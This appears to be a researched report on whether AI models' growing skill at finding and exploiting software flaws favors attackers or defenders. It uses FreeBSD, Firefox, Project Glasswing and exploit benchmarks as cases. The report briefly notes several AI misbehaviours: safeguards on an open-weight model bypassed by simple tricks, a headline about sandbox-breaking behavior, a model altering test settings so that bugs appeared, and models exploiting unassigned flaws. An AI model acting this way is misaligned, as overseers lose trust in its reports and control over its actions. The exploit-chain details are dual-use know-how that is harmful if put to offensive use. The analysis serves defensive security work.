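# Whether AI gains in finding software vulnerabilities favor attackers or defenders

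## From software flaw to attack or fix

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a defect in a program that lets someone do what the program should prevent, such as reading another user's files or taking control of the machine. Defenders, including the people who write and maintain the software, outside researchers, and the organizations that run it, look for flaws to remove them. Attackers, such as criminals and intelligence services, look for flaws they can use to break in. Until recently, both relied on a small number of human experts, helped by automated tools that caught only some kinds of mistakes. Since 2024, large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have done a growing share of the search, and as of late 2026 they are finding thousands of flaws. People disagree about which side this helps, largely because defenders and attackers both start by reading the code and noticing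 what is wrong with it.

### Finding and confirming a flaw

FreeBSD is a free operating system that many servers run. It includes the Network File System (NFS), which lets computers share files. One part of NFS checks who is connecting. For 17 years, it copied data from incoming messages into a space with 96 free bytes, but the only length check allowed up to 400. The excess, up to 304 bytes that the sender could choose, overwrote neighboring memory, including the place where the computer keeps track of which instruction to run next.

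Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found this flaw in early 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described the procedure in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a security vulnerability. The model first ranked the files from 1 to 5 by how likely each was to hold a serious flaw, and separate copies of it then took one file each. Each copy read the code, guessed what might go wrong, and ran the program to test the guess, repeating this until it either reported a flaw with steps to reproduce it or stated that it had found nothing. A last copy screened out reports that were correct but trivial. The search of FreeBSD took several hours and covered hundreds of files.

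The older automated method is fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs and watches for failures. Fuzzing works well, but it often misses flaws that only a very unlikely input triggers. Carlini and colleagues give an example from FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on. FFmpeg numbers the slices that make up a video frame and uses the number 65,535 to mean "no slice here". If an attacker builds a frame with 65,536 slices, one real slice gets that number, and the program treats a nonexistent neighbor as part of the picture and writes outside its memory. Ordinary video has a handful of slices per frame, so random changes to it will almost never trigger the flaw. Fuzzers and human reviewers missed it for 16 years, although it can be found by reading the code closely enough.

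A suspected flaw still needs to be confirmed. Memory errors like these two are easy to confirm because a standard checking tool stops the program when it accesses memory it shouldn't. Logic errors are harder to confirm. A login page that admits people without a password does nothing forbidden at the machine level, so a person or a model has to judge what its developers intended. The usual evidence for a flaw is a proof of concept, a demonstration that triggers the vulnerability. Often it only crashes the program, which falls short of a usable attack.

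### From report to installed fix

A defender who has confirmed a flaw normally reports it privately to the software's maintainers. Somebody then has to triage the report, which means checking it, removing duplicates and deciding how urgent it is. Anthropic hired outside experts to do part of this before sending its reports, and in 89% of 198 cases their severity rating matched the model's exactly. The maintainers then write a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, and test that it breaks nothing else.

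Models help with patches too. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) introduced tools meant to automate patching as well as find flaws, and by November the company's GPT-6 Cyber model was proposing patches for the Firefox browser, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). A maintainer still has to accept the change and release it. In April 2026 Carlini and colleagues wrote that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found. That figure is weak evidence about how fast flaws can be fixed, because the findings were only some weeks old and Anthropic was reporting them slowly to avoid overwhelming volunteers.

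Once a fix exists, the flaw usually becomes public under a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the standard identifier and record of a disclosed vulnerability. The FreeBSD flaw is CVE-2026-4747. Administrators learn from the publication what to update, but attackers also learn where to look, and they can compare the old code with the patched code to see which lines changed. From then on the flaw is an n-day, a vulnerability that has been disclosed, usually with a fix, but can still be exploited on machines without the fix.

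The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible to attackers and its installation on a given machine. On a phone that updates itself overnight, the gap may close in a day or so. On a legacy system, meaning equipment or software still in use that rarely or never receives updates, it may never close, as can easily happen with an old factory controller.

### From flaw to working attack

An attacker who finds a flaw first has good reason to keep it secret. A flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about or hasn't yet fixed is called a zero-day, and an attack that uses it is a zero-day attack. Instead of searching for a flaw, an attacker can also wait for a patch and work backward from it to find the flaw it fixes, which is called an n-day.

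Either way, the attacker needs an exploit, which is working code or a method that uses a vulnerability to achieve an effect. A proof of concept can fall far short of that. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) point out in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that an attacker may be unable to turn a crash into an exploit, and that an exploit that works reliably in a test setup may still fail against a well-defended target.

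The FreeBSD case shows what the extra work involves. The server drops any message without a valid 16-byte handle, and an attacker needs the machine's identity number and last start time to compute one. Mythos Preview found that the server answers a different request without a login, and that the answer reveals enough to work out both. The overflow had room for only 200 bytes of attack data, but the attack needed more than 1,000, so the model split it across six messages. Five place pieces in memory, and the sixth uses them to add the attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log in as administrator. The model did this without human help after the initial prompt.

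It mattered that this stretch of code lacked two common protections. One puts a secret value beside a buffer so that an overflow can be detected. The other shuffles the addresses of the system's code in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know what to overwrite. Linux does shuffle its addresses, so Mythos Preview often had to chain flaws together there, using one to read memory and learn the layout and another to write to the right place. In nearly a dozen cases it chained two, three or four flaws, always in attacks by someone who already had an ordinary account on the machine. It also found Linux flaws that an outsider could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of those. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the skill of building complete attacks out of such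 parts worried them more than that of finding complex flaws.

The number of flaws falls at each step from detection to exploit. In OpenAI's later work on the Linux kernel, GPT-6 Cyber flagged 2,308 potential flaws, reproduced 1,726 and helped write exploits for 948, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*. A headline about "vulnerabilities found" could refer to the 2,308 flagged or the 1,726 reproduced.

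An attacker who has an exploit still has to find machines running the vulnerable version, reach them, get in undetected, and do something worth the effort once inside. AI has a role in these steps too. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) noted that AI companies' security analyses indicate that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools in their operations. Many intrusions don't require a software flaw, since a stolen password is often enough.

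When investigators see a vulnerability used in a real attack, it may enter a catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps one, and the security firm VulnCheck keeps a broader one. An attack that nobody notices adds nothing to either catalog.

### Which steps the two sides share

Attackers and defenders both read code and confirm flaws, so a model that gets better at these tasks helps whichever side uses it. Writing exploits is mostly attackers' work, but defenders do it too. From the FreeBSD source code alone, Carlini and colleagues might have expected the secret-value protection to block an attack. By building the exploit, they learned that it did not, and therefore how urgent the fix was. The remaining tasks differ for each side, since defenders must release a fix and get it onto machines, which takes the cooperation of maintainers and administrators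 who may have other priorities, while attackers must break in without being caught.

How much a better model helps either side depends on how much of the total cost lies in the steps it improves. Pesoli and colleagues write this down for defenders. In their model the cost of one accepted fix is

(C_G + C_V + C_R + C_T) / (N × π)

where C_G is the cost of generating candidate reports, C_V of checking them, C_R of preparing patches and tests, and C_T of the maintainers' triage, review and release. N is the number of candidates and π the share that turn out to be real vulnerabilities. Take some invented figures: 100 candidates, half of them real, at $10 each to generate and $100 each to check, with $1,000 of patching and review for every real one. A fix then costs $1,220. If a new model generates candidates for nothing, a fix costs $1,200. The saving becomes large only when models also take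 over checking and patching, or when a greater share of what they report is real. The formula stops at the released fix, so the cost of installing it on every affected machine comes on top.

### From Big Sleep to the models of late 2026

In October 2024 a Google agent called Big Sleep, running on the model Gemini 1.5 Pro, found an exploitable memory flaw in SQLite, a database engine built into much other software. Google Project Zero (2024), the company's zero-day hunting team, believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used real-world software. The team had given the agent recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related mistakes. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day they heard of it, before it reached an official release, so there was no patch gap. The team then failed to find the same flaw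 with 150 processor-hours of fuzzing. Even so, it judged that a fuzzer built for a particular target would probably do at least as well as the agent. In July 2025 Google announced a second SQLite find, CVE-2025-6965, which The Hacker News' *Google AI "Big Sleep" Stops Exploitation of Critical SQLite Vulnerability* (2025) reported was present in every version before 3.50.2. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reported that the score of OpenAI's best models on hacking challenges rose from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025.

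The larger jump came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It could also write exploits on its own, which the company's previous model had almost always failed to do. Anthropic held it back from general release and gave selected organizations early access for defensive work, under a program called Project Glasswing. Their head start was short, because in June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards. GPT-6 Astra followed in September and was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own scheme for rating dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) defines such a model as one that, given suitable tools and access, can discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work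 out how to exploit them without step-by-step direction.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presented a model trained specifically to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities, which the company offers to approved customers. Four days later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described two versions of one underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is available to organizations that apply and pass a check. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 vulnerabilities that were already public, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Such scores may overstate a model's skill, because it may remember published flaws from its training data. The zero-days are better evidence of skill, and there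 are now a great many of them. Monthly disclosures of vulnerabilities from all sources more than doubled during 2026.

### The offense–defense balance

The offense–defense balance is how much money, labor and time attackers need to succeed compared with how much defenders need to stop them. Because the balance is relative, a model that halves the resources everyone needs to find flaws can shift it either way or leave it unchanged. If finding flaws takes most of an attacker's resources but only a small part of a defender's, the model helps the attacker more. If attackers put most of their effort into getting in undetected, it may help them little.

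Whether attackers or defenders gain more when a model gets better at finding flaws depends on the period and on whose systems are considered. In the case of CVE-2026-4747, a server whose administrator installed the fix on the first day is safer than it had been for 17 years. A server that nobody updates is still vulnerable, and the flaw's details, which perhaps no attacker knew before, are now public. In the weeks before the fix, the risk depended on whether anyone else had found the same mistake.

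That last point depends on overlap, the share of flaws found by one side that the other side also finds. Fixing a flaw deprives attackers of it only if they had already found it or would have found it later. If the overlap is small, defenders could fix a thousand flaws and attackers would still have almost all of theirs.

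## The case that better flaw-finding favors defenders

### Holley's argument

The overlap between the flaws attackers and defenders find stops mattering if defenders can find every flaw. Bobby Holley, chief technology officer for Mozilla's Firefox browser, thinks they soon will, at least in software like Firefox. Holley made the case in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* in April 2026, just after Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview had found.

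Holley concedes that attackers have had the advantage. A browser exposes a lot of code to hostile web pages, and defenders have to secure all of it, while an attacker needs only one flaw. Mozilla never expected to remove every exploitable flaw, so it tried to make attacks so expensive that only groups with practically unlimited budgets could afford one, and even they would hesitate to use it on an unimportant target and risk losing it.

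Holley argues that attackers had an advantage because the best people could find flaws that machines missed. Fuzzing took little effort, but it covered some parts of the code much better than others. Finding the remaining flaws required scarce experts who could reason through the source code. An attacker could devote months of an expert's time to finding one flaw, while a defender would have needed the same effort for every part of the program.

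Making flaws cheap to find could help defenders more than attackers, even if both benefit. Suppose a hypothetical program has 100 parts, one in five has a serious flaw, and an expert needs three months to examine a part thoroughly. An attacker will find a flaw after examining about five parts, which takes 15 months. A defender who wants to find every flaw must examine all 100, which takes 25 years. Now suppose a model can examine a part just as well for $100. The attacker pays about $500 and the defender $10,000. The defender still pays 20 times as much, but almost any software company can afford $10,000, and once it has fixed every flaw, attackers have none left to find.

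This works only if the model finds what an expert would find. Mozilla's engineers have studied the work of top security researchers for years, and Holley writes that they have found no category or complexity of flaw that people can find and Mythos Preview can't. Their judgment is informed, but Mozilla can compare the model only with flaws that somebody has reported, so it wouldn't know about any that both the model and the experts missed.

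The supply of flaws must also be limited. Holley points out that an elite human researcher could have found every flaw the model found. Some commentators expect future models to discover kinds of vulnerability that people can't understand. Holley doubts it, because programmers build software like Firefox out of modules so that people can reason about whether it is correct, and that limits how strange its flaws can be. Holley concludes that the defects are finite and that defenders will be able to find them all. (Whether later scans of Firefox bear this out is a separate matter.)

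Holley cautions in a footnote that as AI writes more software, programs may outgrow human understanding, and their flaws may become more complex at least as fast as models get better at finding them. Holley therefore wants critical software such as browsers and operating systems to stay understandable to people. This is a substantial concession, since programmers use the same models to write code as to check it.

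### Advantages that attackers can't copy

Holley's argument is about the cost of searching. Defenders also have some advantages that would remain if both sides had the same model and budget.

The makers of a program have its source code, systems for testing it and the authority to change it. A company that keeps its source code private can give that code to a model, while an outsider's model has to work from the finished program. Mozilla doesn't have this advantage with Firefox, because the browser's source code is public. But it built its scanning system on testing infrastructure developed over years, and its engineers could tell the system's builders which reports were useful. Mozilla can also remove every flaw on a list of 271, including those that an attacker with the same list could exploit.

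Makers can also scan new code and fix its flaws before release, so that attackers never get to exploit them. Big Sleep caught its first SQLite flaw at this stage, and Mozilla plans to scan each change as it enters the Firefox code. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* reported that many of the companies with early access to Mythos Preview were already using it to check code before release. The DeepLearning.AI article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* likewise predicts that defenders will gain the advantage in the long term as flaws become easy to identify. Attackers with an equally good model gain nothing from flaws already caught before release, but a better model might find flaws that the earlier scan missed, so makers will have to scan old code again whenever models improve.

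A third advantage is that one fix protects everyone who installs it. Firefox 148, released in February 2026, delivered its fixes to hundreds of millions of people. An exploit can also work against millions of people, but each use risks revealing it, while a fix keeps working. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier agreed with Holley that the technology favors defenders, provided they can patch their software and get the patches to users quickly. Browsers, which mostly update themselves, meet that condition about as well as any software does.

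Layered defenses help too. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a separate process with few privileges. An attacker who takes over that process still needs another flaw to reach the privileged parent process, and often a way around the operating system's own protections. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of holding a usable flaw for each of two layers. If the chances are independent, a complete attack is possible 25% of the time. If defenders halve the attacker's chance at each layer, that falls by three quarters, to about 6%. The real gain is probably smaller, because someone who can find a flaw in one layer is more likely than average to find one in the next. Mythos Preview is also good at chaining flaws together, as its attacks on Linux showed, but it still needs a flaw for each layer.

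### Firefox, February to April 2026

The Firefox work began as a test of Anthropic's models. By late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 could reproduce nearly all the known vulnerabilities in a standard set of tasks, so Anthropic built a harder set from old Firefox flaws. Its next model, Opus 4.6, reproduced many of those. But information about the old flaws might have been in its training data, so the researchers asked it to find new ones in the current version of Firefox.

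The researchers started with the part of Firefox that runs web pages' JavaScript code. After twenty minutes, Opus 4.6 reported a use-after-free, a bug in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, which may let an attacker fill that memory with their own data. While the researchers were checking and reporting it, the model produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla asked them to send everything in bulk without checking each crash first. Over two weeks, the model scanned nearly 6,000 files, and Anthropic submitted 112 reports.

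Mozilla judged 22 of these to be security vulnerabilities and rated 14 of them high severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it fixed in all of 2025. According to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*, some of the 90 lesser bugs were the kind fuzzing usually catches, but the model also found types of logic error that fuzzers had missed. Each report came with a small test case that reproduced the problem, and engineers began adding fixes to the code within hours. The work was still a strain, and Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, said in Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) that Mozilla had mobilized much as it would for a security incident.

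Anthropic also asked Opus 4.6 to turn the flaws into exploits. In several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, it succeeded with two flaws, and both exploits worked only in a test version of the browser without the sandbox. Anthropic concluded that models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, which gave defenders the advantage, but warned that the gap was unlikely to last very long. Defenders could count on it for only about a month. By April, Mythos Preview had produced 181 usable attacks from Firefox flaws, according to *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), an essay by Schneier and David Lie on Schneier on Security.

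Meanwhile, Mozilla had built its own scanning system. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that Mozilla's engineers had tried older models such as GPT-4, which read the code without running anything and raised too many false alarms. The new system lets a model write and run test cases. In the basic prompt, the model is told that a given part of the code contains a bug and asked to find it and build a test that triggers it. Many copies work in parallel on separate virtual machines, each examining one file. Further steps remove duplicates and pass the rest to engineers.

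A memory error counts only if it triggers the checking tool, AddressSanitizer. Otherwise the system tells the model to keep working. In Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*, Grinstead reported fewer than 15 false positives. Most arose because the model changed the starting conditions, for example by turning on a setting meant for testing.

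The system's search for sandbox escapes starts from the premise that an attacker already controls a sandboxed process. The model is therefore allowed to rewrite the Firefox code that runs inside the sandbox, but no code outside it, and then try to break into the parent process. Fuzzers are notoriously bad at finding such escapes. Mozilla began this search with Opus 4.6, found many previously unknown flaws, and switched to Mythos Preview when it got access.

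Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Some were old, including a 20-year-old flaw in the code that transforms documents from one format to another. Another resembles the FFmpeg flaw. A table with more than 65,535 rows on a web page overflowed a 16-bit number that Firefox used to lay the table out, and fuzzers had missed this flaw for years too.

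In 2025 Mozilla fixed between 17 and 31 security bugs in Firefox each month, according to a chart reproduced in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Willison, 2026). It fixed 61 in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April. The April figure includes 271 bugs that Mythos Preview found and Mozilla fixed in a single release, 41 that outsiders reported, and 111 others that Mozilla found internally. Mythos Preview also found about a third of those 111, which were fixed in other releases. The rest were split about evenly between other models and older methods such as fuzzing. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

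The rise from 22 to 271 doesn't measure how much better Mythos Preview is than Opus 4.6, because the 22 came from two weeks' work by outsiders and the 271 from a system that Mozilla had built for its own code. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) makes a similar point about companies with early access generally. The number of flaws they found rose steeply in April and May, but their spending on the search probably rose too, and earlier models were already good at finding flaws. It makes little difference to Holley's argument whether the improvement came from the model or the system around it, as long as defenders can afford both.

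In most cases, an attacker would need to combine several of the 180 high-severity flaws to take over someone's computer. Mozilla gives that rating when a flaw produces a dangerous kind of crash. It generally doesn't check whether anyone could build an exploit, because it assumes somebody could with enough effort and would rather have its engineers fix more flaws.

Outside researchers had escaped the sandbox several times in recent years by tampering with prototypes in the parent process. Prototypes are shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit properties, so altering one may make every object based on it misbehave. Mozilla froze the prototypes by default, so that nothing could alter them, instead of fixing each case separately. Its engineers found in the scan logs that the model had tried this route repeatedly and that the frozen prototypes had stopped it every time. This is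 better evidence for layered defenses than any count of fixes, because a capable model was trying to get through. It also shows that defenders can sometimes block a whole class of attacks without finding the individual flaws.

### Project Glasswing and the head start

Attackers will eventually get models as good as those defenders have now. If defenders get them some months earlier, they can fix the flaws that such a model finds before attackers can search the same code with an equally good one. Those fixes will remain in place after attackers catch up.

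Anthropic designed Project Glasswing around this idea. *Project Glasswing* (April 7, 2026) named twelve launch partners: Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Mythos Preview, which they could use to secure their own software and open-source software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organizations.

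Cheng and colleagues gave Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits as a main reason for not releasing it generally. Epoch AI put the model about seven months ahead of the trend on tests that mostly measure exploit-writing, but found it unclear how far the model had advanced at finding flaws. So the program may have helped defenders more by keeping a better attack tool from everyone else than by improving their own search for flaws.

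In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organizations from more than 15 countries, including some in power, water, healthcare and communications. It chose organizations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

Many others could not join Glasswing. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, notes that Anthropic's existing rules shut out companies based in or controlled from China and Russia, such as Huawei and Kaspersky. Independent researchers, who search other people's software and often sell their findings to its makers, had only public models. That was a loss, because before the launch individual researchers had found about a third of the disclosed flaws in the products of the launch partners and IBM, which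 joined in May. But Mosk also found that the share of these companies' flaws that attackers were already using at the time of disclosure fell after the launch, as the head-start argument would predict. In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a broader program with three levels of access, to which other security professionals can apply.

The length of the lead depends mostly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers can't monitor how people use them, and users can remove their safeguards. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far they trailed closed models. The best one it had tested by July 2026, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, matched closed models from four months earlier on short hacking tasks and almost seven months earlier on long simulated attacks.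 In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI warned that these gaps did not predict how soon an open model would match Mythos Preview, which had been an unusually large jump.

Later that month, it still looked as if that might take a while. AISI and its US counterpart tested Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against 76.2% for the leading US models, and never ran code of its choice, the most serious result. The US models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws.

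By September Zhipu AI had released GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that it could build complete exploits on its own, and that simple tricks bypassed its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They wrote that models about as capable as Mythos Preview had now arrived. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu AI and has reason to stress the dangers of open models, but an outside estimate is similar. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind the best closed models. The launch partners therefore had perhaps half a year's lead, and the organizations that joined in June had less than four months.

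Defenders could get a new lead with each new model if developers keep giving them early access. Attackers would then always be searching software that defenders had already searched with a better model. This depends on the best closed models staying ahead of open ones, and AISI's figures suggest that this gap has narrowed.

### Software that needs more than a few months

A lead of half a year was enough for Firefox, which already had a scanning system, a large team and a way to reach its users quickly, but much of the world's software has none of these. Even for large companies, the lead may be short. Jacobs reports in *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150* that Holley has spoken with executives who expect to reassign thousands of engineers for months to work through the flaws in their companies' software. Holley also worries about the small teams and volunteers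 who maintain much open-source software, because many have neither access to the best models nor time to deal with the flaws they find.

Schneier and Lie add that about fifty organizations can't supply the expertise that all this software needs. They expect models to do best on software that resembles their training data, such as browsers and the Linux kernel, and worst on industrial control systems, medical devices, regional banks' software and older embedded systems. This weakness may not protect those systems from attackers, because an attacker who knows a particular kind of controller well could supply the knowledge that the model lacks, while the controller's maker may have no access to the model. CyberScoop points to forgotten firmware and routers whose manufacturers have gone out of business, which are even harder to secure.

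Anthropic accepts much of this. It said in April that defending the world's infrastructure might take years, while AI would advance substantially within months, and in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the best tools. The expansion to power, water and healthcare partly addressed this need. Shared code also spreads the benefit beyond the members. When someone fixes a flaw in Linux or FFmpeg, every manufacturer that builds on that code can adopt the fix without using the model, though it still has to ship the update to its customers.

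Defenders keep some advantages when the lead ends. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use open-weight models too. These models can also be cheap: AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed models it matched or approached. A regional bank that would never send its code to an outside company can run such a model on its own machines. Attackers will have the model by then too, so the bank has to move fast, but it still has the source code and the right to change it.

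This answer fails for software that nobody maintains. If a router's manufacturer has closed, there may be no one who has the source code or who can write or distribute a patch. If a model finds a flaw in that router, the owner can at best replace the router.

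## The case that it favors attackers

Those who expect AI to help attackers more think that maintained software has a milder form of the abandoned router's problem, because much of a defender's work begins only after somebody has found the flaw. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, and Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, predict that attackers will benefit more in the short term. Both groups think the balance could later shift toward defenders, so they disagree with Holley mainly about how long that will take and how much harm attackers will do in the meantime.

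### One flaw is enough

An attacker needs only one usable flaw, so a defender has to close all of them. Holley accepts this and answers that models will let defenders find every flaw. But finding nearly every flaw may not be enough. In a program with 100 serious flaws, the maker might have a 90% chance of finding and fixing each one, and attackers a 10% chance of finding it. If all these chances are independent, attackers will find an average of one flaw that the maker missed, and they have a 63% chance of finding at least one.

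If both sides then get a better model, and the maker finds 95% of the flaws while attackers find 30%, that chance rises to 78%, even though the maker has halved the number of flaws left in the program. If models improve further, and the maker finds 99% while attackers find 50%, it falls to 39%. These invented figures probably overstate the risk, since both sides would tend to find the easiest flaws. But they show how better models could help attackers at first and defenders later, which is roughly what Guo and colleagues predict.

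The argument is weaker than it sounds for a single well-protected program, because someone who takes over one Firefox process still has to escape the sandbox. It is stronger for an organization that runs hundreds of programs. Mozilla only has to secure Firefox, but a hospital that uses Firefox also depends on its mail server, its scheduling software and the software on its scanners. An attacker who can't get in through the browser can try the others.

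### Attackers can afford to fail

Current models are useful but unreliable, and Guo and colleagues argue that attackers can tolerate their mistakes more easily than defenders. An attacker can easily rerun or adjust a failed attack. A faulty patch may break a customer's system, so people have to check patches before release, which uses up some of the time the model saved. Detection tools have a similar problem, because false alarms disrupt legitimate work and a single miss may let an attacker in.

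If one in five of a model's exploits works, an attacker who can test them will use that one and discard the rest. But even if 95% of the model's patches work, the software's maker can't release them unchecked, because one in twenty would fail.

Some of this difference is only apparent. Makers can also throw away bad patches, as long as their tests catch them. And once attackers leave their own test machines, a failed exploit may crash the program, alert the owner and give away a zero-day that cost a lot to find. Cheng and colleagues note that attackers may get only one try, so reliability matters a great deal in exploits that people buy and sell. Models are getting better at writing reliable exploits. For one flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the published exploits worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time.

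Even so, an exploit is usually easier to test than a patch, because it only has to do one thing on one kind of machine. A patch must not break anything that customers do with the program.

### Exploit-writing has caught up

Those who expect attackers to gain doubt that models can stay good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them, because both skills depend on understanding what code does. Anthropic saw such a gap in February 2026, when Opus 4.6 found many flaws in Firefox but could exploit hardly any. Had the gap lasted, each new model would have favored defenders. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview for hacking. As Mosk notes, its hacking ability came with better reasoning about code and greater autonomy.

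Epoch AI points out that early tests were too easy to show how far ahead Mythos Preview was at writing exploits. Researchers published two harder ones in May 2026. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) contains 898 real flaws that developers had already fixed: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8, the JavaScript engine used in Chrome, and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It had two hours to write an exploit that ran code with privileges an attacker shouldn't have. Mythos Preview succeeded with 157 flaws and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 120.

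The researchers had switched off standard protections, such as shuffling memory addresses. When they repeated the successful attempts with the protections on, Mythos Preview still exploited 45 flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 21. The protections, some of them decades old, therefore stopped most of the attacks, but far from all.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested models on 41 flaws in V8 with its normal protections on. The models received the patch for each flaw and had three attempts. The paper divided exploitation into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. Mythos Preview reached the last step on 18 flaws. No other model reached it in the standard setup, although GPT-5.5 did once when it ran in OpenAI's own coding tool.

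| Model | ExploitGym, protections off (of 898) | ExploitGym, protections on (of 898) | ExploitBench, full code execution (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Some of the low numbers may understate what the models can do, because Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave up after deciding that a flaw was unexploitable. By contrast, when the researchers gave Mythos Preview six hours, it continued to exploit more flaws after the first two.

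The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has also used ExploitBench. Mosk reports that Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7. These scores measure the share of attack goals a model achieves, so a model can score around 40 with hardly any complete exploits.

AI-written exploits are cheap by the standards of expert work. GPT-5.5 averaged about $35 per attempt on ExploitGym, so its 898 attempts cost about $31,000, or about $260 per working exploit. By the same calculation, Opus 4.6 cost about $1,300 per working exploit. On the harder V8 flaws, Mythos Preview cost about $204 per attempt, or roughly $1,400 for each flaw it fully exploited. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any of these flaws.

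OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI suspected the model might have seen the flaws in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 V8 flaws disclosed between June and August. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 39.0% on that version and 42.4% on ExploitGym. Mythos Preview's 157 successes on ExploitGym amount to 17%, though the two models may have had different time limits.

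While working on the newer V8 flaws, Astra found two zero-days and used them in an exploit. Similarly, in ExploitGym, Mythos Preview took control through a flaw other than the assigned one in 69 further cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 90. The models may have already known some of these flaws, since the software was old, but in other cases they found a more useful flaw close to the assigned one or looked for a new way in. This is good evidence that finding and exploiting flaws are hard to separate, because a model that gets stuck on one flaw can look for another.

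Defenders can also use an exploit to judge how urgent a fix is, as the FreeBSD case showed. Lee and Brumley suggest that if a model can turn a reported flaw into full control of a program, the program's maker should fix that flaw first. Human judgment may be a poor substitute for this test, since Mythos Preview once carried out a plan that Lee and another exploit writer had discussed and rejected as too complex. OpenAI offers models for authorized exploit validation as part of its Daybreak program.

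An attacker needs an exploit to use a flaw, but a software maker can fix the flaw without one, as Mozilla usually does. Cheaper exploits therefore help attackers more than defenders. Exploits become more useful to defenders when models report more flaws than engineers have time to fix, because the engineers then need to know which flaws are dangerous.

### The steps after the exploit

An attack takes more than a working exploit. ExploitBench doesn't test whether an exploit works when the attacker is unsure which version the target runs, or whether it gets past security software. ExploitGym leaves out Windows, iOS and Android. In both tests, the model starts with a known flaw. The later steps of an attack also take time and money, though Anthropic notes that exploit-writing used to be the step most limited by a shortage of experts.

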